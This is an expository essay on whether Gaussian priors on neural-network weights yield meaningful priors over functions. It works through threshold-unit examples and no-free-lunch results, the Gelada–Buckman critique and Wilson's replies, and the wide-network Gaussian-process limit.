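# Do priors on neural-network weights give meaningful priors over functions?

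## From a distribution over weights to a distribution over functions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. (Here the term also covers biases, the constants that units add to their sums.) Training usually means searching for one setting of the weights that makes the outputs match a set of examples. A Bayesian neural network instead uses a probability distribution over settings. The user chooses this distribution before seeing any data, updates it using the data, and predicts by averaging over the settings that remain plausible. The initial distribution is called the weight prior. In practice it is nearly always an isotropic Gaussian, which means that the weights are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance.

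Hardly anyone has prior beliefs about weights, but people do have beliefs about predictions, for instance that house prices vary smoothly with floor area. Neal (1994) acknowledged in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, the thesis that started much of this field, that the prior over network parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, still list among the standard complaints that weight-space priors "are seen as meaningless". Whether that complaint is fair depends on what distribution over functions the weight prior produces and on what "meaningful" means.

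### The Bayesian recipe

A network with weights w maps an input x to an output f(x; w). *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes a plain kind of network in which the input passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to it. The network's depth is its number of hidden layers, and a layer's width is its number of units. Once the architecture (the depth, widths and activation) is fixed, w determines the function.

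Now let p(w) be the weight prior and D the training data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed labels if w were the right setting. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the revised distribution over weights:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, regards this averaging, more than the prior or Bayes' rule, as what makes a method Bayesian. The data rarely determine a large network's weights, so many settings fit the training examples but give different predictions for new inputs. Averaging over the settings includes these differences in the model's uncertainty, whereas using a single setting leaves them out.

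Ordinary training fits into the same picture as a shortcut: find the one w at which the posterior is highest and use only that. Maximising the posterior is the same as minimising −log p(D | w) − log p(w). The first term is the usual training loss. For an isotropic Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so the second term is ‖w‖²/2τ² plus a constant. The whole problem becomes

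minimise: training loss + λ‖w‖², with λ = 1/(2τ²)

which is training with an L2 penalty, one of the oldest ways of keeping weights small. A prior with τ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5, and a much broader one with τ = 10 to λ = 0.005.

A Gaussian prior on the weights has the same effect as an L2 penalty on the location of the posterior's peak, but we can infer little about the rest of the posterior from this equivalence. Wilson points out that a completely flat prior has no effect on where the peak lies, yet can have a large effect on the average over the posterior.

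### Many weights, one function

A preference for small weights does not directly give a preference about functions, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Kobialka and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, one output, M hidden units and no activation function. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by one weight and then by another, and the network adds up the results. The network therefore has 2M weights, but it can only compute a straight line through the origin. The line's slope stays the same if one doubles a unit's first weight and halves its second, flips the signs of both, or swaps two units. To find out how probable a given slope is, one has to add up the prior over every weight setting that yields it.

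Going from weights to functions changes the shape of the distribution. If the slope of a line is a single weight with a standard normal prior, it lies within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. With one hidden unit, the slope is the product of two independent standard normal weights. Its mean is still 0 and its variance still 1, but it now lies within 0.1 of zero about 22% of the time. Multiplying the weights makes nearly flat lines more likely, even though neither prior was chosen to favor them.

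The general object is the induced function prior, the distribution over functions that results from drawing weights from the weight prior and running the network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, write it as

P(f) = ∫ 1[f(·; w) = f] p(w) dw

where the indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the network with weights w computes f and 0 if it doesn't. P(f) is therefore the share of random networks that turn out to compute f. For this to be an ordinary probability, "function" has to mean something discrete, and in their setup it means the list of class labels that the network gives on a fixed, finite set of inputs. When outputs are real numbers, any exact function usually has probability zero, and one works with the joint distribution of the outputs at a few chosen inputs. "It is this distribution that really matters", as Neal (2004) put it in *Bayesian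 Methods for Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial. Sampling from it takes no training whatsoever: draw some weights, run the network, look at the outputs.

Conditioning on data also looks simpler from the side of functions. Suppose a function counts as fitting the training set S only if it reproduces every label, so that the likelihood is 1 or 0. The marginal likelihood, the probability that a function drawn from the prior produces the observed labels, is then a plain sum:

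P(S) = the total of P(f) over all functions f that fit S

A function that fits the data has posterior probability P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Every other function has posterior probability zero. If two functions fit and one is a thousand times as probable as the other under the prior, it is also a thousand times as probable under the posterior. The ranking among functions that fit therefore comes entirely from the prior, and this ranking is what people mean by the inductive bias of a Bayesian learner.

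Neal did this for a toy classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. Of 10,000 lines drawn from the prior, 450 correctly separated seven labelled points, so the marginal likelihood is about 0.045. Those 450 lines are a sample from the posterior, and the fraction of them that put a new point in a class is the predicted probability of that class. Neal added that the technique would not work for realistic problems, because almost no lines drawn from the prior fit a larger dataset.

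### A network with two weights

A single threshold unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is small enough to work out by hand. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ have independent standard normal priors.

On the input (0,0) the sum is always 0, so f(0,0) = 0 for any weights. That leaves three inputs, and so eight conceivable functions. The output on (1,0) depends only on the sign of w₁, the output on (0,1) only on the sign of w₂, and the output on (1,1) only on the sign of w₁ + w₂.

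| Function | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Weights that compute it | P(f) | After observing f(1,0) = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| constant zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | both negative | 1/4 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | both positive | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > 0 > w₂, sum positive | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x₁ and not x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | w₁ > 0 > w₂, sum negative | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > 0 > w₁, sum positive | 1/8 | 0 |
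| x₂ and not x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | w₂ > 0 > w₁, sum negative | 1/8 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The lines w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 0 cut the plane of possible weight pairs into two wedges of 90 degrees and four of 45. The Gaussian is the same in every direction, so each function's probability is the angle of its wedge divided by 360 degrees. AND has no wedge because it would need two weights that are both zero or less but have a positive sum. XOR has none either, because it would need two positive weights with a sum of zero or less.

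Suppose we observe a single training example, f(1,0) = 1, and want to predict f(1,1). The functions with nonzero prior probability that fit the example are OR, x₁, and "x₁ and not x₂". Their total prior probability is 1/2, which is the marginal likelihood. OR and x₁, which together have prior probability 3/8, give f(1,1) = 1, so the predicted probability that f(1,1) = 1 rises from 1/2 to (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4. Under a uniform prior over the eight functions, the prediction would stay at 1/2, because four functions fit the example and two of those output 1 on (1,1).

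So a weight prior that is the same in every direction has produced an uneven prior over functions. It makes OR twice as probable as x₁ and gives AND and XOR zero probability. No amount of data can make AND or XOR probable, because they lie outside the support, the set of functions to which the prior gives nonzero probability. If the training labels followed AND, their marginal likelihood would be zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

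The same pattern holds with more than two inputs. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that for a threshold unit of this kind with n binary inputs, the number of input patterns on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. In the table, where n = 2, zero, one, two and three ones each have a total probability of 1/4. With seven inputs, the constant-zero function therefore has probability 1/128, compared with 1 in 2¹²⁸ under a uniform prior over all functions of seven binary inputs. The theorem holds for any weight distribution that is symmetric under flipping the sign of each weight, not only the Gaussian.

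### Three things "meaningful" could mean

People who argue about whether weight priors are meaningful are often answering different questions.

The least demanding one is whether the induced function prior is well defined, which it is for any finite network with a proper weight prior and the usual activations. The probabilities in the table above add up to 1, and a larger network differs only in that nobody can write its table down. In *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, Alberts and Bilionis (2025) treat the map from random weights to functions as a random field, a standard object in probability theory, and then say that the prior "is rarely meaningful" for Bayesian neural networks. These claims are consistent, because their complaint is that nobody can tell what constraint a given weight distribution places on the network's outputs.

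That complaint is about whether a person could look at the induced function prior and agree that it describes what they believed before seeing the data. In the two-weight example, they would have to believe that OR is possible and AND is impossible. Someone might, but people don't choose Gaussian weights for that reason. Fortuin (2021), in the review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, says that orthodox Bayesians want a prior to reflect beliefs accurately, and warns that the standard Gaussian is not the uninformative choice it seems to be. In high dimensions, almost all its mass is in a thin spherical shell. With a million weights of standard deviation 1, the length of the weight vector is 1,000, give or take about 1. Fortuin takes this as a sign that the prior reflects no useful knowledge. The shell alone doesn't show that, because what matters is which functions the weights in it produce.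 For the threshold unit, multiplying both weights by a positive number doesn't change the function, so confining the weights to a circle would leave the function prior unchanged.

Translating a belief into a prior is hard even without a neural network. For the straight-line classifier in the tutorial, Neal wanted lines that were equally likely to lie at any distance up to three from the origin, so he drew each line's nearest point to the origin uniformly from a disc. A plot of sampled lines showed too few lines near the origin, because little of a disc's area is near its centre. He fixed this by drawing the distance and direction separately. Looking at functions drawn from the prior before using any data is called a prior predictive check. For large networks, it is often the only practical way to find out what a prior implies.

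Wilson is more willing to treat a vague prior over parameters as a fair description of what a modeller believes, since modellers often want a particular functional form and have no preference among its settings. That seems right, but the modeller's beliefs about functions then have to be built into the architecture. Someone with no preference among the settings of a threshold unit has still committed to 3/4 in the example above, perhaps without realising it.

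The most demanding test of a prior is whether, among the functions that fit the training data, it gives most of the probability to ones that are also right on new inputs. Wilson holds that neural networks do this for the problems people usually give them, while Gelada and Buckman have argued that a Gaussian weight prior does not ensure it. A prior can pass this test without expressing what its user believes, if it predicts well for reasons the user could not have stated, and a prior that does express the user's beliefs can generalise badly because those beliefs are wrong.

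### Why some inductive bias is unavoidable

Under a prior that gives every function equal probability, training examples provide no information about the labels of unseen inputs. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, establish this, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version by counting. If there are n inputs and k possible labels, and we observe the labels of m inputs, exactly k^(n − m) functions fit the observations. At any input outside the training set, these functions split evenly among the k labels. The prior therefore leaves each label at probability 1/k, however many examples we have observed. This is why the probability stayed at 1/2 in the two-weight example.

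They illustrate this with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set, after someone has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. About 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, and just as many of them send 0 to 9 as send it to 0. One of those that send 0 to 9 is a cubic polynomial (in arithmetic modulo 19). The cubic and the identity function fit the observations equally well, so any preference for the identity must come from assumptions made before seeing the data.

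This result does not prove that all learning methods are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that a uniform distribution over labelings is itself a strong assumption, because it means that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones. They note that Boole made the same observation in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag. A weaker claim survives their criticism: any rule that makes predictions from data alone will do badly in some situations where another rule would have done well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, and the question is how well that bias suits the problems at hand. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks' biases are well aligned with it.

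Calling the bias a preference for simplicity does not help either, because simplicity depends on the language of description. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior is a preference for short descriptions in some language, since one can design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the functions the prior makes most probable. A prior therefore favours generalisation only relative to a range of problems. The threshold unit's 3/4 helps if the true function is OR, but if it is "x₁ and not x₂", the uniform prior's 1/2 would have been closer.

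## The argument that Gaussian weight priors ignore generalisation

In January 2020 the machine-learning researchers Carles Gelada and Jacob Buckman published a blog post, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, arguing that a Gaussian prior on weights probably gives useless predictions if one does the Bayesian inference properly. Gelada had written on Twitter about a month earlier that Bayesian neural networks make no sense. Wilson had answered at length, and the two felt that most of the replies had missed their point. (They later revised the post, by their own account without changing its content.)

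Gelada and Buckman's criticism is narrower than the tweet suggests. They accept Bayesian inference in general and want good uncertainty estimates, but they argue that nobody knows how probable different functions are as answers to classification problems. A Bayesian neural network replaces that unknown distribution with a convenient one, q(f), so its uncertainty estimates can only be as good as q.

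The first defence of q they consider is that an uninformative prior is the safe choice when the true distribution is unknown. Hardly anyone would say this about functions. Wilson agrees that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, because it amounts to white noise. The second defence, from Wilson, is that the network's architecture turns a vague prior over weights into a structured prior over functions. The disagreement is about whether that structure has anything to do with generalisation.

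### Networks that fit the wrong labels

The argument starts from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result without adjusting any settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reproduced all the random labels and scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reproduced every training label but scored 85.75% on the test images. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

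Weight decay, the L2 penalty that corresponds to a Gaussian prior, mostly did not prevent this. Inception and the fully connected networks still fit the random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay, but AlexNet did not.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fit every training label at every level of corruption, and the test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased.

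### The derivation

Let D be a training set with correct labels and f* the true function. Gelada and Buckman imagine a larger dataset C, which contains D plus further inputs, at least one of them with a wrong label. Since networks can fit corrupted labels, we can train one to fit C. The function it computes, f_θ, fits D as well as f* does, because D is part of C, but it gives the wrong output for some input x outside D.

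They call a prior generalisation-agnostic if q(f*) ≈ q(f_θ), that is, if it gives similar probability to functions that generalise well and functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Both functions have a likelihood of 1, so Bayes' rule gives

q(f* | D) = q(f*) / q(D) ≈ q(f_θ) / q(D) = q(f_θ | D)

The posterior doesn't favour the true function over the bad one. Gelada and Buckman conclude that inference with such a prior can never reduce the uncertainty about the right output for x, no matter how big D is.

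This conclusion is correct for a uniform prior over all functions, where it restates the no-free-lunch result. The equation also holds for other priors, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

Even a threshold unit with two weights is a counterexample. Suppose the true function is x₁. The function "x₁ and not x₂" also fits the training example f(1,0) = 1 but is wrong on (1,1), and it has the same probability as x₁ before and after the update. The prior is therefore generalisation-agnostic between these two functions. Yet the training example raises the probability of the right output on (1,1) to 3/4, because OR also fits the example and agrees with x₁ on (1,1).

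Comparing two functions can also mislead in the other direction. If f* were a million times as probable as any single bad fit, but there were a trillion equally probable bad fits, f* would end up with about a millionth of the posterior. What matters for the prediction at x is the total:

probability of the right label at x = P(D with the correct label for x added) / P(D)

Both quantities on the right are marginal likelihoods, which count every function that fits, so f* and f_θ have no special role in the result.

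### "No matter how big the dataset is"

The training set rules out any particular f_θ as soon as it includes an input on which f_θ is wrong. For the uncertainty to persist, each larger dataset needs a new function that fits it but is wrong elsewhere, and each of these functions must be about as probable as f*. This can't continue indefinitely under a fixed prior that gives f* nonzero probability, because the probabilities of all functions sum to 1.

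We can work out how long it can go on from an old bound that Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses to explain why large networks generalise. Suppose the n training examples are independent random draws and we fixed the prior P beforehand. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits all n examples has

error rate of f ≤ √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

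If a function f_θ fits 50,000 examples but is wrong on half of all inputs, setting δ to 0.01 and solving for P(f) shows that its prior probability must be below 1 in 10^10,000, whatever prior we chose. So when the dataset is large and f_θ generalises very badly, a "generalisation-agnostic" prior, which gives f* about the same probability as f_θ, must give the exact true function almost no probability.

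A real network's prior might well do that. A random function is unlikely to match the truth on every possible photograph, and even a good prior could spread its probability over a vast number of functions that are each nearly right. This is another reason to add up the probabilities of all the functions that fit well instead of looking only at f*.

The bound assumes that the prior stays fixed as data comes in, but in practice people tend to use bigger networks for bigger datasets. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) describes settings in which predictive uncertainty does not shrink as the network and the training set grow together. So one version of Gelada and Buckman's worry remains even with more data, but it is about how the network scales and needs its own argument.

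A smaller problem is that Gelada and Buckman's claim that f_θ will do terribly on any test set is too strong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, performance worsened gradually as the share of random labels rose, so a network that fits a large D and a handful of wrong labels may still generalise quite well. To get a terrible f_θ, one has to add many wrong labels relative to the size of D.

### Density is not probability

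Even if a prior of this kind would be useless, it remains to be shown that Gaussian weight priors are of this kind. Gelada and Buckman give two informal reasons to think they are, in a part of their post labelled "pure speculation". First, a Gaussian density is smooth, so it assigns similar values to nearby weight settings. Second, training almost always moves the weights only a tiny distance from their random starting values, whether or not the labels are corrupted. Good and bad solutions therefore both lie close to the starting point, and the prior density should be about equal for both.

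In a large network, the first reason works only if "nearby" means very close. The vector of a million weights with standard deviation 1, as in the earlier example, has a length of about 1,000. A move of length 10 is only 1% of that. If the move is at right angles to the vector, it lengthens the vector by just 0.05, but the density still falls by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. If the move is straight outwards, the density falls by a factor of more than e^10,000.

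Even equal densities wouldn't make the functions equally probable, because a function's probability is the total prior mass of all the weight settings that compute it. In the threshold unit, the weight pairs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) lie close together and have the same density. The first computes OR and the second computes x₁, but OR is twice as probable because the wedge of weight settings that compute it is twice as wide.

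With more weights, much smaller differences in width are enough to produce a large difference in volume. If the region of weight space that computes one function is 1% wider than another's in each of 10,000 directions, its volume is larger by a factor of 1.01^10,000, or about 10⁴³.

The second reason has the same gap. If training never has to move the weights far, then most random starting points have both a good and a bad solution nearby. But we can't infer from this how much volume either kind occupies. Fractions, for example, lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, but a number drawn uniformly from an interval has probability zero of being a fraction.

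Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the weight settings that generalise well tend to lie in broad, flat regions, where the weights can change without raising the loss much, and that in high dimensions these regions contain most of the posterior mass. They accept that some settings with high posterior density generalise poorly. Wilson later wrote that the settings that overfit are "vastly outnumbered in volume". If that is true, the argument from density fails. But the claim is empirical, and the distinction between density and mass doesn't establish it. Direct evidence has to come from measurements of P(f), such as those in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018).

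### Could the approximations be doing the work?

Gelada and Buckman acknowledge that Bayesian neural networks generalise in practice, which would be puzzling if the networks' priors were generalisation-agnostic. They conjecture that nobody is computing the true posterior. Exact inference is intractable for a large network, so people use approximations, such as the simple distribution closest to the posterior. The result might be far from the true posterior, and might predict well for that reason.

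This would explain the successes, but it makes the view hard to test with ordinary experiments, since a good result could always come from the approximation rather than the prior. Wilson and Izmailov cannot dismiss the view, because they acknowledge that no current sampling procedure comes close to giving independent samples from the true posterior of a Bayesian neural network. The good performance of approximate methods is therefore only weak evidence that the prior is good.

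If the conjecture is right that the approximations are making up for a useless posterior, more accurate inference should give worse predictions. Researchers have since run samplers that use much more computation and can test this.

Gelada and Buckman also mention that ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different starting points, consistently outperform Bayesian neural networks. Wilson and Izmailov reply that this success supports Bayesian averaging, because an ensemble itself approximates the Bayesian average, often more closely than the methods labelled Bayesian.

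### Support and inductive bias

Wilson and Izmailov's main reply is that generalisation depends on both support and inductive bias, and that the random-label experiment is only about support. They apply both terms to datasets instead of functions, so a prior's inductive bias is the relative probabilities it gives different datasets. Fitting random labels shows that random labellings are in the support, but not how probable they are compared with the true labelling.

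Some researchers want the prior's support to be as wide as possible. If the true function is curved, a model that can only represent straight lines will become more confident in a wrong line as data comes in. But wide support isn't enough. The probabilities of all possible datasets (for given inputs) sum to 1, so a prior that spreads its probability evenly over a wide support gives little to each dataset and learns very slowly.

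Wilson illustrates the difference with a degree-150 polynomial, fitted with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power of x. The fit uses high powers only when the data require them. It gives sensible curves for structured data but can also reproduce pure noise exactly, so the polynomial's ability to fit noise does not show that it cannot generalise.

However, an isotropic Gaussian prior would treat every coefficient alike, unlike the penalty in this example. Wilson says that an isotropic prior is bad for a high-degree polynomial, because the resulting model is unlikely to generate data like the data we see. So the prior that Wilson defends for neural networks is, by Wilson's own account, a poor choice for another flexible model. This fits the 2020 paper's remark that the prior over parameters, "in isolation, has no meaning". It also means Gelada and Buckman were right to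 ask for evidence about the combination of prior and network, since a Gaussian isn't a safe default in general.

### What happens when labels are corrupted

To show that neural networks aren't special in this respect, Wilson and Izmailov repeated the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution directly over functions, under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. In their version, values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, so smooth functions are the most probable. They trained ten such models on CIFAR-10, each using 15,000 images to learn to separate one class from the rest, and they predicted the class whose model was most confident.

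| Learner | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (Zhang and colleagues) | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception (Zhang and colleagues) | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Gaussian process (Wilson and Izmailov) | random | 100% | 10.4% |
| Gaussian process (Wilson and Izmailov) | true | 72.8% | 54.3% |

So a model whose prior allows any labelling can still learn from a real one. Its accuracy of 54.3% is far above chance and about as good as that of the fully connected networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which scored between 50% and 54%.

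The match with the original experiment isn't perfect, though Wilson later called it exact. Inception fit the true labels completely, whereas the Gaussian process got more than a quarter of them wrong. This may be partly because each of the ten models was trained on only 10,000 of the 45,000 images outside its own class.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2020) agreed with its view of random labels but thought that this view should have been clear from the start and that the experiment added little. That seems a fair criticism of the accuracy results. They show that a model that can fit noise can still generalise, but this Gaussian process has no weights, so they are not evidence about Gaussian priors on weights.

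In a second, more relevant experiment, Wilson and Izmailov estimated the marginal likelihood of CIFAR-10 labels while corrupting a growing share of them. They used a Gaussian process on two of the classes and a Bayesian PreResNet-20, a convolutional network, on all ten. Both estimates fell as the corruption increased, even though both models could fit fully corrupted labels.

This compares totals, as the derivation should have. Under a uniform prior over functions, the true and corrupted labels would have the same marginal likelihood, so the curve would be flat.

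Revealing the labels one at a time also shows why the slope matters. The marginal likelihood is the product of each label's probability given the earlier labels. Suppose that with two classes and 10,000 images, these probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.7 for the true labels. The true labelling is then 1.4^10,000 times as probable as under pure guessing, a factor of more than 10^1,400. So if a prior makes the true labels much more probable than random ones, earlier labels help to predict later ones under that prior.

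Wilson and Izmailov could not compute either marginal likelihood exactly, so they used a lower bound for the Gaussian process and a rough Gaussian approximation around a single trained solution for the network. If these approximations get worse as the labels get noisier, some of the fall in the curves is an artefact. Wilson and Izmailov also trained the network without weight decay, to make sure it could fit the corrupted labels, so the solution they centred the approximation on was not the peak of a posterior with a Gaussian prior.

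Even an exact curve would not show how much more probable the prior makes true labels than wrong ones. With ten classes, a new image has nine wrong labels, so the right label must be more than nine times as probable as the average wrong one for the model to give it better than even odds. The curve could fall even if the prior made true labels more probable by a smaller factor.

One of their experiments avoids approximate inference. They drew 100 sets of random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and ran the resulting networks on 1,000 handwritten digits. Across the networks, outputs for two images of the same digit were more strongly correlated than outputs for images of different digits, and this held at all three weight scales they tried. Under such a prior, learning the label of one 7 should affect predictions for other 7s more than predictions for 2s. I think this is a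 modest test, because two images of the same digit also tend to have more pixels in common, so many smooth priors would probably pass it.

### Who has to prove what

Gelada and Buckman end by placing the burden of proof on Bayesians. They argue that anyone who says a Bayesian neural network gives good uncertainty estimates is in effect claiming to have a good prior, and should be ready to answer "what evidence are you providing that your priors are any good?"

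Wilson responds to this kind of criticism by asking what the alternative is. Ordinary training also relies on an architecture that nobody can fully justify, and it ignores all the other weight settings that fit the data. Wilson and Izmailov complain of a double standard. This is a good reason not to give up Bayesian averaging in favour of a single trained network, but it doesn't show whether the prior over functions is meaningful. Someone who acts on a predicted probability of 90% needs such predictions to come true about 90% of the time, and whether they do depends partly on the prior. The later *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* calls isotropic Gaussians the "de facto standard" but says it is unclear whether they reflect anyone's true beliefs about the weights or give the best performance.

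## Very wide networks and the Gaussian-process limit

Usually we can study an induced function prior only by drawing random weights and looking at the outputs, but very wide networks are an exception. As the hidden layers get wider, the prior approaches a Gaussian process with mean zero. The kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs, determines this limiting prior completely, and for many networks we can calculate it exactly.

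The idea comes from *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1994), which examines what prior over functions a weight prior implies as the number of hidden units goes to infinity.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with a single hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = b + v₁h₁(x) + … + v_H h_H(x)

Here h_j(x) is the activation of unit j, v_j is its output weight and b is the output bias. The bias and output weights are independent and normal with mean zero. The bias has variance σ_b², and each output weight has variance σ_w²/H.

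Each hidden unit has its own random incoming weights, so the H products v_j h_j(x) are independent draws from one distribution. Each has mean zero and variance σ_w² E[h(x)²]/H, so their sum has variance σ_w² E[h(x)²] for any H. If the activations have finite variance, the sum converges to a normal distribution as H grows, by the central limit theorem. By the same argument, the outputs at several inputs become jointly normal, so the limit is a Gaussian process.

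To get the kernel, multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average over the weights. Products that involve two different units average to zero, because their output weights are independent with mean zero. This leaves

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(x) h(x′)]

The division by H is needed for the prior to have a limit. If each output weight had variance 1 instead, the standard deviation of the output would grow with √H.

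This prior is not isotropic, because weights in different layers have different variances. But Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, describe a way to get the same distribution over functions by giving every weight variance 1 and having the network multiply each sum by σ_w/√H. So to get a function prior from an isotropic Gaussian prior on weights, we also need to know how the network scales its sums.

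In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams calculated the expectation in the kernel for two types of hidden unit and remarked that infinite networks may be easier to compute with than finite ones.

### Deeper networks

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, applied the argument one layer at a time. The sums that enter the first hidden layer have covariance

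K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′)/d

where d is the number of input coordinates. Each further layer with activation φ then turns one kernel into the next:

Kˡ(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)]

The pair (u, u′) is jointly normal with mean zero, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x′, x′), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x′). The calculation for two inputs therefore needs only these three numbers from the previous layer, however wide the network is.

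For the ReLU activation, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, the expectation has a closed form. With σ_b² = 0 and σ_w² = 2, the variance stays the same from layer to layer, and a correlation of cos θ becomes

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

Two inputs at right angles start with a correlation of 0. After one hidden layer it is 0.32 and after two it is 0.49. (More layers push it towards 1, which causes trouble in very deep networks.)

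This derivation has a gap because units in the second hidden layer all receive the same first-layer activations. At finite width they are therefore not independent, and the ordinary central limit theorem does not apply to them. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the layers to infinite width one at a time, starting with the first. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved the result for layers that all grow together, possibly at different rates. They used a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, which may be dependent but have the same joint distribution in any order. The activation function must be continuous and grow no faster than linearly, as nearly all common ones do. Other researchers have extended the limit to convolutional and attention layers.

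### The posterior converges too

A prior that approaches a Gaussian process would be of limited use if the posterior went somewhere else. Hron and colleagues proved that it doesn't. For a bounded quantity h that depends continuously on the function, the posterior average is

E[h × likelihood] / E[likelihood]

with both averages taken over the prior. Convergence of the prior means that averages of bounded continuous quantities converge. If the likelihood is itself a bounded continuous function of the outputs on the training inputs, the numerator and denominator both converge, and so does their ratio, provided that the limiting marginal likelihood is not zero.

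They checked this on a small dataset by drawing two million random networks at each of four widths and keeping each one with a probability that depended on how well it fit the data. The networks they kept are exact samples from the posterior, like the lines in Neal's toy classifier.

| Width of each of three hidden layers | Networks kept out of 2,000,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,187 |
| 10 | 6,796 |
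| 100 | 8,348 |
| 1,000 | 8,596 |

As the width increased, the mean and variance of the predictions became indistinguishable from those of the Gaussian process. The share of networks kept is proportional to the marginal likelihood, which rose by only 3% between widths 100 and 1,000.

The theorem assumes a fixed dataset as the width goes to infinity, so it gives no guarantee for a network whose training set is large compared with its width.

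### Reading the prior as a similarity measure

The kernel determines how the prior generalises from one input to another. Suppose the prior variance is 1 at every input and we observe, without noise, that f(x) = 1. At a new input whose output has prior correlation ρ with f(x), the prediction is ρ, with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). With one hidden layer of ReLU units and the variances above, the prediction is 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47 for an input at 30 degrees to x, and 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.95 for an input at right angles. With more training examples, the prediction is a weighted sum of the kernel values between the new input and each training input.

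This makes some of the prior's assumptions easy to see. In a fully connected network, where each unit receives every value from the previous layer, the kernel depends on the inputs only through their lengths and the angle between them. If we rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same way, these would not change. The prior therefore contains no information about which pixels are neighbours, and someone who believes that neighbouring pixels matter can reject it without running an experiment. (Convolutional networks build in that belief through their connections.)

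The limit also allows a test of Gelada and Buckman's conjecture that Bayesian neural networks work only because nobody computes the true posterior. For regression with Gaussian noise, the infinite network's posterior has an exact formula. Lee and colleagues treated image classification as regression, with a target of 0.9 for the right class and −0.1 for the others, and compared the exact posterior's predictions with those of ordinary trained networks. Their test accuracies with ReLU units were:

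| Training data | Best trained network | Infinite Bayesian network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 1,000 images | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| MNIST, 50,000 images | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 images | 53.1% | 55.7% |

Chance accuracy is about 10% in every row. This Gaussian process is the limit of networks with Gaussian weights, unlike the one Wilson and Izmailov used. Its inference is exact, so its success cannot be due to approximation. Its uncertainty was also informative, since test images with larger predicted variance had larger errors on average.

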